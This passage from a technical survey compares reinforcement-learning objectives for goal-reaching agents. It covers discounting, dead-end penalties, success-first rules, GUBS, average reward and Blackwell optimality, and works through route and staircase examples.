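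*OPSRL-SSP* (2026) uses a variant that raises any cost below ε to ε and leaves the higher costs alone. Per attempt, this adds at most ε times the longest expected arrival time, over all starting states, of the original optimal policy. The bound is useful only if that policy arrives, and a small ε can still add up. Over the slow route's 50.5 expected steps, 0.0001 per step comes to 0.005, half as much as the expected charge for failures. (Reducing ε further makes the problem harder to learn from data.)

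### Requiring arrival, or giving up on it

Guillot and Stauffer instead require the policy to reach the goal in a finite expected number of steps, and look for the lowest-cost policy that does. They assume only that every state has a path to the goal and that no cycle has a negative total cost, so waiting can be free. The robot then has to leave the dock, but without a step cost it gains nothing by leaving early. A policy that leaves with probability 0.001 at each step has the same cost of 5 as one that leaves immediately.

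*Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* adds a time limit that requires a policy's expected arrival time from every state to be at most θ times the shortest possible. In the three-route example with retries, θ = 10 allows the slow route, which takes about 4.5 times as long as the fast one, and rules out the very slow route, which takes 45 times as long. Within the limit, the agent has no reason to hurry unless arriving sooner lowers its costs.

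Bertsekas and Yu also describe a way to compute the unrestricted optimum when no cost is negative. They merge into the goal all the states from which the agent can avoid any further cost. The two assumptions then hold for the new problem whenever the original optimal cost is finite. For the robot, however, the dock becomes part of the goal, so staying there counts as arriving. Collapsing end components is a similar procedure, but it removes the option of waiting and keeps the original goal. Bertsekas and Yu's method solves the stated cost problem correctly, but the agent may never reach the place the designer intended.

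### Weaker conditions and infinite problems

Without the second assumption, the designer has to distinguish the optimal cost over all policies from the optimal cost over proper policies. For the robot, these are 0 and 5. Bertsekas extends the distinction to problems with infinitely many states and non-negative costs, and defines a proper policy as one with a finite cost and a finite expected arrival time. If the cost of each step is bounded and some proper policy has a bounded expected arrival time over the relevant states, the optimal cost over proper policies is the largest bounded solution of the Bellman equation. The optimal cost over all policies is the smallest solution. Value iteration can converge to either, depending on where it starts.

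Unbounded solutions can be even larger and have no meaning for the task. Suppose a positive number x doubles with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise the process ends, all at no cost. The true cost is 0, but assigning each x a cost of x also solves the equation, because half of 2x is x.

If some costs are negative, the unrestricted optimum may not solve the Bellman equation. In an example by Bertsekas and Yu, the agent enters one of two endless loops with equal probability. In each loop its running total alternates between 1 and −1, with one loop at 1 whenever the other is at −1, so the expected total from the start is always 0. Bertsekas and Yu define the value of an endless run as the highest level to which its expected total keeps returning. This value is 1 in either loop and 0 from the start, but the Bellman equation would require the start's value to be the average of the two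 loops' values, which is 1.

The tie-break towards speed can also fail when the agent has infinitely many actions. Bertsekas and Yu give an example in which the agent chooses a number u between 0 and 1 at each step, incurs a cost of u, and leaves the start with probability √u. It then moves to the goal and receives a reward of 1. For a fixed u above 0, the expected total cost is √u − 1, so a smaller u lowers this cost, but at u = 0 the agent never leaves and never receives the reward. With an added step cost δ, the best choice is u = δ, and the agent spends 1/√δ steps at the start on average, which is 100 steps for δ = 0.0001 and 1,000 for δ = 0.000001. The agent's expected arrival time therefore grows without limit as the step cost shrinks.

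## Traps and dead ends: trading speed against the chance of success

Step costs alone cannot rank policies when all of them might fail. In the three-route example without retries, an agent that enters a dead end incurs a cost of 1 per step forever. Even a 1% chance of an infinite cost makes the expected cost infinite. The fast, slow and very slow routes therefore all have infinite expected cost, and so do a route that fails 99% of the time and never setting off.

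If some policy is certain to reach the goal, the infinite penalty for failure is useful because it rules out every policy that might fail. Discounting makes that penalty finite, so a faster policy that risks failure can score better than the certain one.

### Robots near stairs and slopes

*Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2000) studies planning for robots that can fall into traps, such as steep slopes outdoors and staircases indoors. For these robots, reaching the goal often matters more than saving time. Koenig and Liu show that with an undiscounted step cost, the optimal plan is certain to reach the goal if any plan is. Neither a discounted step cost nor a discounted goal reward guarantees this.

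Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 10 steps by passing a staircase, with a 10% chance of falling and never reaching the goal, or in 60 steps by a detour with no risk. Without discounting, the expected number of steps is 60 for the detour and infinite for the short way, so a robot that minimizes this number takes the detour.

With discounting, a robot that arrives after T steps pays 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1), which equals (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). A robot that falls pays 1 per step forever, but the discounted total is only 1/(1 − γ). If the robot arrives with probability p, its expected cost is

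p(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) + (1 − p)/(1 − γ) = (1 − pγ^T)/(1 − γ).

Only pγ^T depends on the route, and it is also the route's value under a discounted goal reward, so the two designs rank all plans the same way. At γ = 0.99, the short way has a cost of 18.6 and the detour has a cost of 45.3, so the robot risks the stairs. It takes the detour only if γ is above about 0.9979.

A discount factor thus makes the penalty for permanent failure finite. At γ = 0.99, lying at the bottom of the stairs forever carries the same penalty as 100 undiscounted steps. At γ ≈ 0.9976, where the fast and slow routes tie, it carries the same penalty as about 420.

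### Discounting as a taste for gambling with time

In *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, Koenig and Liu (2002) explain the trapping by treating the discount as an attitude to risk. Their utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that an agent can choose the plan with the highest expected utility.

Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, derives the connection. With an undiscounted step cost, arriving after T steps gives a total reward of −T, and never arriving gives minus infinity. Now apply the utility function

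U(x) = (1/γ)^x

to the total reward x. Arriving after T steps has utility γ^T, and never arriving has utility 0. The expected utility of a plan is therefore pγ^T, so an agent that maximises a discounted goal reward behaves exactly like one that has a step cost and this utility function.

The function is convex. Its slope increases with the reward, so arriving ten steps early adds more utility than arriving ten steps late takes away. An agent with a convex utility function is risk-seeking, so if two plans take equally long on average, it prefers the one whose duration varies more. This is why, at γ = 0.99, the agent preferred a journey that takes either 10 or 100 steps to one that always takes 50.

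The same curve explains why a discounting agent may risk falling into a trap. Utility approaches 0 as the delay grows, and failure has a utility of 0, so arriving very late is almost as bad as never arriving. At γ = 0.99, arriving after 500 steps has a utility of 0.007. The agent will therefore readily accept a chance of failure in exchange for a chance of arriving early. In Koenig's example, with γ = 0.5, one plan reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise never does, while the other always takes three steps. The risky plan has the higher expected utility, 0.25 compared with 0.125.

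Discounting can encourage risk-seeking even when every plan eventually succeeds. Koenig describes a robot that must stack three blocks in a given colour pattern. Painting a block takes three minutes and always works, while moving a block onto another takes one minute and works only one time in ten. Painting alone completes the task in exactly six minutes. With a discount factor below about 0.39 per minute, the best plan relies on lucky moves instead. Below about 0.01, the best plan takes 21 minutes on average but can finish in three. Designers normally use much higher factors, so a gamble on time alone has to be very attractive to change the plan. In the staircase example, an ordinary factor of 0.99 was enough to change it.

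Koenig, Muise and Sanner, in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, describe extreme risk-seeking as "hoping for the best case" and note that people facing a single high-stakes decision are usually risk-averse. Reversing the curve of the exponential function would make an agent risk-averse about time, but it would also give failure a utility of minus infinity, so the three routes would tie again.

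### Deleting the traps before planning

Koenig and Liu's remedy, the Selective State-Deletion Method, lets a designer keep an ordinary discounted planner. The underlying idea, described in Koenig's thesis, is to remove, before planning, every state from which no plan is certain to reach the goal and every action that could lead to such a state. In the staircase example, this removes the bottom of the stairs and the short way past them, so the robot takes the detour at any discount factor.

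Koenig proves that after the deletion, the plan with the highest expected utility always reaches the goal. Suppose the best plan might fail. Then it must sometimes visit a state from which it has no chance of success, although another action there would give it some chance. Failure has utility 0 and any arrival has positive utility, so switching to that action would improve the plan, which contradicts the assumption that it was the best.

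Deleting the unsafe plans doesn't change how the agent values time. Among the safe plans, it still favours early arrival and will risk arriving late for a chance of arriving early. The method also needs at least one safe plan. In the three-route example, every route can lead to a dead end, so the method would delete all three.

### A finite price for failure

In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) propose two ways to compare policies when failure is unavoidable. One is to charge a finite penalty D once, when the agent enters a dead end, instead of charging for every step spent there. If a route succeeds with probability p and takes T steps whether it succeeds or fails, its expected cost is T + (1 − p)D.

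| Route | Expected cost | With D = 100 | With D = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 + 0.10D | 20 | 60 |
| Slow | 50 + 0.01D | 51 | 55 |
| Very slow | 500 + 0.01D | 501 | 505 |

The slow route is better than the fast one if 0.09D exceeds 40, so D must be above about 444 steps. The designer therefore has to decide how many steps a permanent failure should count as. If D is below that threshold, an undiscounted agent takes the fast route, as a discounted agent does at γ = 0.99.

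Many training setups end an attempt at failure and add no further penalty, which amounts to D = 0. If each step carries a penalty, the agent then does best by ending the attempt as soon as it can. For example, a robot near a staircase would throw itself down the stairs if that ended the attempt soonest.

A penalty can also make a state look worse than a dead end even though the goal is still reachable from it. Kolobov and colleagues describe a state with one action, which reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end with penalty D. If the action costs ε(D + 1), the state's expected cost is D + ε, which exceeds the penalty however large D is. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state by paying D, so no state can have an expected cost above D. Mathematically, giving up works like an extra action in every state that is certain to reach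 the goal at a cost of D, so the standard shortest-path theory applies again.

In the three-route example, an agent with this option gives up at the start if the penalty D is below about 11.1, takes the fast route if D is between 11.1 and 444, and takes the slow route if D is higher. A low penalty can make the agent choose the riskier fast route or not try at all.

The right penalty depends on the problem. If the fast route's chance of success were 0.98 instead of 0.90, the threshold would rise from 444 to 4,000. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) proves that for any fixed penalty D, there is a problem in which the agent chooses a policy that does not maximize the chance of success. Kolobov and colleagues prove that for any given problem, a high enough D produces a policy that does. They know of no principled way to calculate D in advance but found it easy to guess in practice. On 21 benchmark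 planning problems, D = 500 was enough, and raising it to 500 million changed the solution time by at most a factor of 1.5.

### Success first, cost second

Kolobov and colleagues' other proposal treats the penalty for failure as infinite. The agent first maximises its chance of reaching the goal, then breaks ties between policies by minimising the expected cost of the successful attempts. This rule is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In the three-route example, the agent rejects the fast route for its lower chance of success, then prefers the slow route to the very slow one because 50 is less than 500.

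Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, independently proposed the same rule and illustrated why costs should count only when the agent succeeds. In one example, a policy's first action has a cost of 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.9. Otherwise it leads to an intermediate state, where a second action, also with a cost of 1, reaches the goal with probability 0.5. The policy succeeds with probability 0.95 overall, and its successful attempts have an average cost of (0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 2)/0.95 ≈ 1.05. Another policy succeeds with probability only 0.05 but starts with an action that has a cost of −1. Its expected total cost is −0.9, so an agent that minimises ordinary total cost chooses it, while an agent that puts success first rejects it.

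The agent first finds the highest achievable chance of success from each state and discards every action that would reduce it. It then solves a shortest-path problem with the remaining actions, using transition probabilities adjusted to describe only successful attempts. If an action leads from state s to state s′ with probability q, the adjusted probability is q × P(s′)/P(s), where P(s) is the highest achievable chance of success from s. Dead ends have P = 0, so they disappear from the adjusted problem, and expected costs are finite again.

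This also solves the go-or-wait problem. Waiting and going still tie in the first stage, but with a positive cost per step, waiting forever has an infinite cost in the second. Step costs therefore prevent endless postponement here without reducing the chance of success.

A discount factor close enough to 1 often leads to the same choice, but not if some dead ends cost more than others. Suppose the slow route's dead end costs 20 per step and the fast route's costs 1. An agent minimizing discounted cost then compares 0.90γ^10 for the fast route with 0.80γ^50 for the slow route and picks the larger. It takes the fast route at every γ, although that route fails ten times as often.

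Teichteil-Königsbuch found this kind of failure in experiments. On two standard benchmarks where all dead ends had equal costs, discounted planners found the same policies as the lexicographic rule once γ was high enough. In a grid where doors could close permanently and the cost of being shut in depended on the door, the discounted planners did not find the policy with the best chance of success. In a variant where passing a door could make the goal disappear, they achieved the best chance of success but took a route to the goal with a much higher cost, because failing there had a lower cost.

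### How long a detour is a small gain worth?

Freire and Delgado object that the lexicographic rule allows no compromise. In their river example, a person can walk up to 9,999 metres along the bank before swimming across, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. The current may carry a swimmer towards a deadly waterfall, so starting farther upstream is safer, but only the bridge is completely safe. A person following this rule always walks to the bridge, even if swimming from a much nearer point would be almost as safe. They prove that the extra cost can be arbitrarily large and the gain in the chance of success arbitrarily small.

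An agent that puts success first would take the million-step route to raise its chance of success from 0.99 to 0.9901, as would an agent with an undiscounted goal reward. With a finite penalty D, an agent would take that route only if D were at least about 10 billion steps. Taking the longer route for this gain is especially hard to defend if the probabilities are estimates, since reliably telling 0.9900 from 0.9901 would take millions of trial runs.

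Kolobov and colleagues' reply is that the rule is meant for failures that no saving can offset. They contrast two cases:

- A music fan remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a much cheaper airline journey might miss its connection. Failure costs only the price of the ticket, so the fan should take the airline, and a finite penalty describes the problem well.
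- A group of climbers plans an ascent of Mount Everest. Failure may mean death, to which a climber may assign an infinite cost, so the group should choose the plan with the best chance of success and consider other costs only to break ties.

This reply works if failure really is that bad and the probabilities are accurate. But the Everest example also shows that maximising the chance of arrival protects against disaster only if the disaster is failing to arrive. A climber who stays at base camp never reaches the summit, so the rule treats staying there as certain failure, no better than certain death. Yet someone who placed infinite value on their life would stay.

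### GUBS: a bounded value for time

Freire and Delgado's alternative, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), gives each attempt the score

u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and u(C) if it does not,

where C is the attempt's total cost and K is a bonus for success. The function u falls as the cost rises but stays between a lowest value and a highest value. If K is larger than the gap between them, every successful attempt scores higher than every failed one, however long it took. The agent maximises the expected score, so it can still accept a slightly lower chance of success if that saves enough time.

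Since u is bounded, so is the amount of success the agent will give up. Suppose u lies between 0 and 1. A policy that succeeds with probability P scores at least KP. A policy with a lower success probability P′ scores at most (K + 1)P′, which assumes that every success is free and every failure infinitely costly. The agent can therefore prefer the less reliable policy only if

P′/P > K/(K + 1).

For the fast and slow routes, P′/P is 0.90/0.99 = 10/11. With K = 10, the agent never prefers the fast route, however long the slow one takes. No discount factor or finite penalty guarantees this without information about the routes' lengths.

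*GUBS criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2023) introduced the term α-strong priority for this kind of guarantee. It means that in every problem, the chosen policy's chance of success is at least α times that of any alternative. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) uses the example of a traveller at home at 11 a.m. who must be at the airport by 11 p.m. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, and leaving in two hours succeeds with probability 0.998. Lexicographic rules have α = 1, so the traveller leaves now. Discounts and finite penalties guarantee only α = 0, which doesn't exclude staying at home. With GUBS, a designer can set α to 0.998, which permits the later departure but excludes staying at home.

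Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, analyse GUBS with an exponential u. If each step costs 1 and u(C) = γ^C, a route's expected score is

pγ^T + Kp.

This is the discounted goal reward plus K times the chance of success. At γ = 0.99, the slow route beats the fast one once K exceeds about 2.4, well below the 10 needed for the guarantee. The next table adds the million-step route to the original three and compares the agent's choices.

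| Objective | Choice among three routes | Choice with the million-step route added |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted step cost, no penalty | Undefined | Undefined |
| Discounted step cost, γ = 0.99 | Fast | Fast |
| Finite penalty, D = 500 | Slow | Slow |
| Success first, cost second | Slow | Million-step |
| GUBS, γ = 0.99 and K = 10 | Slow | Slow |

An agent using GUBS still prefers 50 steps to 500, but this preference weakens as time passes. With K = 1, an agent that begins at the start of the three routes takes the fast one, which scores 1.71 against 1.59 for the slow one. If it has already spent 87 steps getting there, it takes the slower, safer route, because the delay has shrunk the discounted part of both scores but left the part for success unchanged. Freire and colleagues prove that once the accumulated cost is high enough, the optimal policy maximizes the chance of success and uses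 cost only to break ties.

The drawback is that the agent has to track its accumulated cost, and the best action can differ for every combination of state and accumulated cost. Freire and colleagues' exact algorithm therefore needs a lot of memory, although their approximate versions use less, with a small loss in performance. Crispino and colleagues' 2024 method avoids computing the whole policy in advance. At each step, it simulates possible futures from the current state, scores them with GUBS and takes the action with the best estimate. On some problems this is faster than the exact algorithms, but the policy is only approximately optimal.

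GUBS doesn't necessarily balance cost and success better either. Freire and Delgado tested it on a 5-by-100-cell version of the river problem, where the bridge route took 201 steps. With K = 1, the theory guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.5, and the agent achieved more than 0.96 at each of three current strengths. For the two weaker currents, discounting, a finite penalty and GUBS offered similar combinations of cost and success. For the strongest current, GUBS gave a lower chance of success at the same cost, though a flatter utility function reduced the difference.

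## Average reward: when speed matters and when it does not

An average-reward objective has neither a discount nor a step cost. The agent maximises its gain, the long-run average reward per step:

g = lim E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N] / N as N → ∞.

The formula weights every step equally, but the agent may still have a reason to hurry, depending on what happens after it reaches the goal.

### What follows arrival

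Suppose the agent returns to the start after every attempt, successful or not, like a delivery robot with an endless supply of parcels. The gain is then the expected reward per cycle divided by the expected cycle length. The fast route has by far the highest gain, at 0.90/10 = 0.09, compared with 0.99/50 = 0.0198 for the slow route and 0.99/500 = 0.00198 for the very slow one. In 1,000 steps, the agent can make 100 attempts on the fast route, with about 90 successes and 10 failures, or 20 attempts on the slow route, with about 19.8 successes and 0.2 failures. The agent accepts fifty times as many failures per step as on the slow route because each failure uses up only the ten steps of the attempt.

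The agent hurries because every step spent on one delivery postpones all the later ones, not because of a discount. A discounted agent that restarts in the same way also takes the fast route at every γ, even at 0.999, where it would take the slow route if it had only one attempt.

If each failure also costs F steps of repair before the next attempt, the gain becomes

g = p / (T + (1 − p)F).

The slow route now beats the fast one only if the repair bill F exceeds 390, the same threshold as in the shortest-path version with retries. The thresholds match because, when each success earns 1, the gain is one divided by the expected time per success, so maximising the gain minimises that time.

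The answer changes if the goal is absorbing (the agent stays there) and gives a reward of 1 per step forever, as with a machine that keeps producing once someone has switched it on. The gains then equal the success probabilities, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99. Because a finite delay has no effect on an infinite average, the slow and very slow routes tie, and the million-step route, with a success probability of 0.9901, would beat both.

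If the goal gives a reward only once, every route has a gain of 0, and so does never setting off. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that this is the usual way to model a task that ends, with a final state that gives no reward, and that every policy then has the same gain.

Finally, suppose the agent restarts after a success but a failure is permanent. The fast route averages 9 successes before the first failure and the other two average 99, but all three eventually fail, so their gains are again 0. A perfectly safe route that took a million steps would have a gain of one millionth, which would make it the only optimal choice.

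| What follows an attempt | Gain, fast | Gain, slow | Gain, very slow | Best by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart at once | 0.09 | 0.0198 | 0.00198 | Fast |
| Restart, with 1,000 steps of repair after a failure | 0.0082 | 0.0165 | 0.0019 | Slow |
| Goal pays 1 per step forever | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Slow and very slow tie |
| Goal pays once | 0 | 0 | 0 | All tie |
| Restart after success, permanent failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | All tie |

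### Bias, the first tie-breaker

When policies have the same gain, the usual next criterion is the bias, the total reward that a policy gains or loses relative to its own long-run average before it settles down:

h = Σ (E[R_t] − g).

When a goal gives reward forever, a route with success probability p has a gain of p but receives no reward for its first T steps. It falls behind its average by p at each of those steps, so its bias is about −pT. The bias is −9 for the fast route, −49.5 for the slow one and −495 for the very slow one. The fast route has the highest bias, but its lower gain already rules it out. The other two have equal gain, so an agent that uses bias to break ties chooses the slow route over the very slow one. Such an agent therefore prefers speed, but never accepts a lower chance of success to get it.

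Delaying rewards by a single step is enough to change the bias. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) compares two loops that an agent can repeat forever. One yields the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and the other yields 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Both have a gain of 1, but their biases are 0.5 and −0.5, so the first loop ranks higher on bias.

Even then, an agent that has settled on the first loop can go round the second loop once and return without lowering its bias, because it collects the same total in the same two steps. As in go-or-wait, this measure does not penalize a single postponement, although a policy of always postponing is worse. Schneckenreither's algorithm therefore also learns values with the average reward subtracted, first with a discount factor of 0.999 and then, for actions that still look equal, with 0.8. In his test, the two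 actions scored 0.493 and 0.492 at the higher factor, and 0.555 and 0.145 at the lower one. Using discounting to break ties restores a preference for early reward.

### Veinott's ladder

Gain and bias are the first two rungs of a ladder of criteria that the mathematician Arthur Veinott introduced in 1969. For γ just below 1, the discounted value of any policy splits into parts of different sizes:

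v_γ = g/(1 − γ) + h + terms that vanish as γ → 1.

As γ approaches 1, the first part grows without limit, so any difference in gain eventually outweighs everything else. If the gains are equal, the biases decide, and if those are equal too, the largest of the vanishing terms does. Veinott calls a policy n-discount optimal if, against every other policy and from every state,

lim (v_γ(this policy) − v_γ(other policy)) / (1 − γ)ⁿ ≥ 0 as γ → 1.

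When n = −1, n-discount optimality is gain optimality, and when n = 0 it is bias optimality. Raising n can only remove policies from the optimal set. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that once n reaches the number of states, the remaining policies are exactly the Blackwell optimal ones, which are optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

The three routes show why a designer may have to climb past the second rung.

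| Criterion | Goal pays 1 per step forever | Goal pays once |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (n = −1) | 0.90, 0.99, 0.99 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Bias (n = 0) | −9, −49.5, −495 | 0.90, 0.99, 0.99 |
| Next criterion (n = 1) | Not needed | −9, −49.5, −495 |

The second column has the same entries as the first, moved down one row. A payment of 1 per step from step T onwards is worth γ^T/(1 − γ), which is the value of a single payment of 1 at step T divided by 1 − γ. A discounted agent therefore ranks the routes identically in the two models at every γ, and so does a Blackwell optimal agent. An agent that considers only gain maximises its chance of success when the payment repeats every step, but has no preference between routes when the payment is made once.

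When there is only one reward, the bias equals the expected total reward, so bias optimality is equivalent to setting γ = 1 and leaves the slow and very slow routes tied. Dewanto and Gallagher give a similar three-state example in which two policies each collect a total reward of 2 before stopping. The policies have the same gain and bias, and only the n = 1 criterion separates them.

### The limit γ → 1 is not the same as γ = 1

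A short calculation shows what the ladder means for an agent that is trying to reach a goal. Let T be the arrival time, which may be random, and let p be the chance of success. The earlier approximation γ^T ≈ 1 − (1 − γ)T, which holds when (1 − γ)T is small, gives the discounted value of a single goal reward as

E[γ^T; success] ≈ p − (1 − γ) · p · E[T | success].

In the notation on the left, failures count as zero. The first term is the chance of success. The second subtracts 1 − γ for each time step, counting only successful attempts. For γ = 0.9999 the approximation gives 0.8991, 0.9851 and 0.9405 for the three routes, and the exact values are 0.8991, 0.9851 and 0.9417. For γ = 0.99 it fails badly on the very slow route, giving −3.96 for a value that cannot be negative.

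As γ approaches 1, the time penalty shrinks towards zero, but the probability of success, p, does not. Any difference in p, however small, therefore determines the ranking once γ is close enough to 1. When p is equal, the time penalty determines the ranking, because it stays above zero at every γ below 1. Success therefore comes first and speed second, as in the lexicographic planning rule. At γ = 1, there is no time penalty and only p matters.

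*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes the difference in the average-reward setting as the order of two operations. A designer can let γ go to 1 in the objective and then find the best policy, or find the best policy for each γ and then let γ go to 1. With the three routes and a single goal reward, the first order leaves two optimal routes and the second leaves one.

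### How close to 1 is close enough?

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) calls this threshold the Blackwell discount factor and defines it as the lowest value above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. For the original three routes it is about 0.9976, where the fast and slow routes tie. Adding the million-step route raises it to about 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, because that route takes nearly a million extra steps and increases the success probability by only 0.0001.

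Every finite MDP has such a threshold. Under a fixed policy, the value of each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless the values are always equal, they can tie at only finitely many discount factors. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, there are finitely many ties in total, and the policies' rankings stay the same for all discount factors between the last tie and 1.

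Below the threshold, the best policy can change more than once. In an example by Grand-Clément and Petrik, one action earns 1 immediately, a second is worth 6γ − 8γ² and a third is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is best for γ below 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again above 1/2, except that the third ties with it at exactly 3/4. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4, although the Blackwell optimal action is already optimal from 1/2 onwards. They also construct problems in which the optimal policy switches between two policies any number of times, at any chosen values of γ. So if a designer raises γ until the agent's behaviour stops changing, the behaviour may still change again at a higher γ.

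Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the threshold always lies below 1 − η, where

η = 1 / (2 · N^(N/2+2) · (L + 1)^N), N = 2S − 1, L = 2S · r · m^(2S) · 4^S.

Here S is the number of states, m is a common denominator for all the probabilities and rewards, and r is the largest numerator among the rewards. The proof treats a discount factor γ at which two policies tie as a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients that also has a root at γ = 1. It then uses a known minimum distance between the roots of such polynomials.

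The guarantee covers every finite MDP with rational entries, but it is extremely conservative. For three states, probabilities in tenths and rewards of 0 or 1, η is about 4 × 10⁻⁵², so the safe discount factor has more than fifty nines after the decimal point. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds this to 1. A planner that knows the model can still use the bound by computing with enough digits, and Grand-Clément and Petrik obtain an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but the bound has no practical use for an agent that learns by trial and error.

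Later work has tightened the estimate without changing the overall conclusion. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) reduces the number of nines needed in the discount factor by a factor proportional to the number of states, and gives bounds for the intermediate optimality criteria in Veinott's hierarchy. All its upper bounds can still be exponentially close to 1, and general lower bounds remain an open problem. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) extends bounds from MDPs to two-player games by fixing one player's policy, which leaves the other player with an ordinary MDP.

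These are worst cases, and a typical task may have a far lower threshold. But *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* observes that one discount factor works for every problem in a finite collection if it exceeds the highest of their thresholds, so a single problem like the million-step route would determine how high the shared discount factor must be.

In practice, γ can also be too close to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a computer with finite precision then loses the smaller terms of the expansion and may find only a gain-optimal or bias-optimal policy. At γ = 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, the slow route is worth only about 0.00000004 more than the very slow one. An agent whose value estimates are off by a thousandth will not detect this difference, so in practice it is indifferent to speed even though its objective slightly favors the faster route.

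### The case for maximising the average directly

If the right discount factor is unknown and possibly unusable, an obvious alternative is to maximise the gain directly. Naik and colleagues recommend this for continuing tasks, which have no natural end, such as routing internet traffic, managing a warehouse or cooling a data centre.

Part of their argument concerns the definition of an optimal policy, which under discounting is one that has the highest value from every state. When an agent can represent every possible policy, such a policy always exists. A neural network of limited size cannot represent them all, and among those it can represent, one may be better from some states and another from others, so that none is optimal by this definition. If the starting point does not matter in the long run, each policy has a single gain, so any two policies can be compared.

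A designer could instead average the discounted values over states to get one number. Weighting the states by where the agent starts gives too much importance to the beginning of an endless task. If the designer weights them by how often the agent visits them, the average equals g/(1 − γ) for every γ, so the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

Ordinary discounted algorithms can fail to maximise the gain because they choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, which depends on γ. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after several steps. If both loops take five steps and the 2 comes on the last, the agent takes the smaller reward whenever γ is below about 0.84, which halves its long-run average reward. Removing the discount makes the agent choose the larger reward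 here, but it changes nothing in the example with three routes and restarts.

The gain is a loop's total reward divided by its length, so it does not depend on when in the loop the reward arrives. Reaching the reward sooner raises the gain only if it also lets the agent start again sooner. For the same reward, a loop half as long has twice the gain.

The argument about function approximation applies to continuing tasks, as Naik and colleagues say. In a task that ends, the sum of rewards already gives each policy a single number, so the argument offers little reason to use average reward for an agent that has to reach a goal only once. The designer would also have to specify what happens after the agent reaches the goal for the gain to be meaningful.

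Average-reward methods are also harder to build than discounted ones. Dewanto and Gallagher note that without a discount, updates no longer shrink the gap between two sets of value estimates by a fixed factor, so basic value iteration may not converge. They also note that the simpler algorithms need to know, or assume, whether every policy leads to a single long-run pattern of behaviour, which is hard to check in an unknown environment. Grand-Clément and Petrik add that a tiny change in a policy can cause a jump in its gain. In go-or-wait, if the goal gives a reward of 1 per step forever, an agent that goes with probability 0.001 at each step has a gain of 1, the same as one that goes at once, but an agent that never goes has a gain of 0. The gain stays at 1 as the probability of going approaches zero, so it gives no warning to a learner that makes small improvements. The bias would give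 a warning, because it falls from −1 for an agent that goes at once to −1,000 at probability 0.001, and then without limit.

### Several long-run behaviours

In the simplest average-reward problems, the agent can undo any mistake because it can get from every state that matters to every other, so the best achievable gain is the same wherever it starts. The three-route problem differs from these when the goal and the dead end are both permanent, because a single attempt decides which one the agent stays in forever.

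Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, study such problems. In a multichain MDP, some policy can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Their examples are a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb again, and one that takes a risky route and damages its parts. They argue that any real system with irreversible decisions has this structure, so methods that assume otherwise leave out the cases in which caution matters most.

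The optimal gain in a multichain problem satisfies two nested equations. The first concerns where the agent ends up:

g(s) = max over actions of E[g(s′)].

The second considers only the actions that achieve this maximum, and concerns what happens on the way:

g(s) + h(s) = max over those actions of (r + E[h(s′)]).

The go-or-wait example shows what the second equation adds. If the goal gives a reward of 1 per step forever, the first equation for the start is g = max(1, g), the same equation that had too many solutions under an undiscounted goal reward. With g = 1, going and waiting tie. The second equation then requires 1 + h(start) to equal the larger of h(goal) for going and h(start) for waiting. Only going can satisfy this, because waiting gives no reward in a step that would need to give the average of 1. A false gain of 1.5 also fails, because the first equation would leave waiting as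 the only action, and waiting would have to give 1.5 per step. Together, the two equations fix the correct gain and rule out waiting forever, which the undiscounted Bellman equation could not do.

Yu and Heidt's basic algorithm is told which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. It divides the states into regions within which the agent can move freely, and learns the best average reward for staying in each region. It then learns when to stay and when to leave, treating a region's average reward as a one-time reward for deciding to settle there. They prove that the resulting policy eventually has the optimal gain from every state. But one trajectory may not visit all the relevant regions, so the agent may need experience from several starting points.

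A policy with the optimal gain can still lose a lot of reward along the way. In one of their examples, an agent in a three-state region can earn 2/3 per step by staying, or leave through an exit for a state that pays 1 per step forever. It can go straight to the exit and lose K, or take a route one step longer and collect a reward of 2. Both policies have a gain of 1, so both are optimal, although the direct route leaves the agent K + 2 worse off and K can be arbitrarily large.

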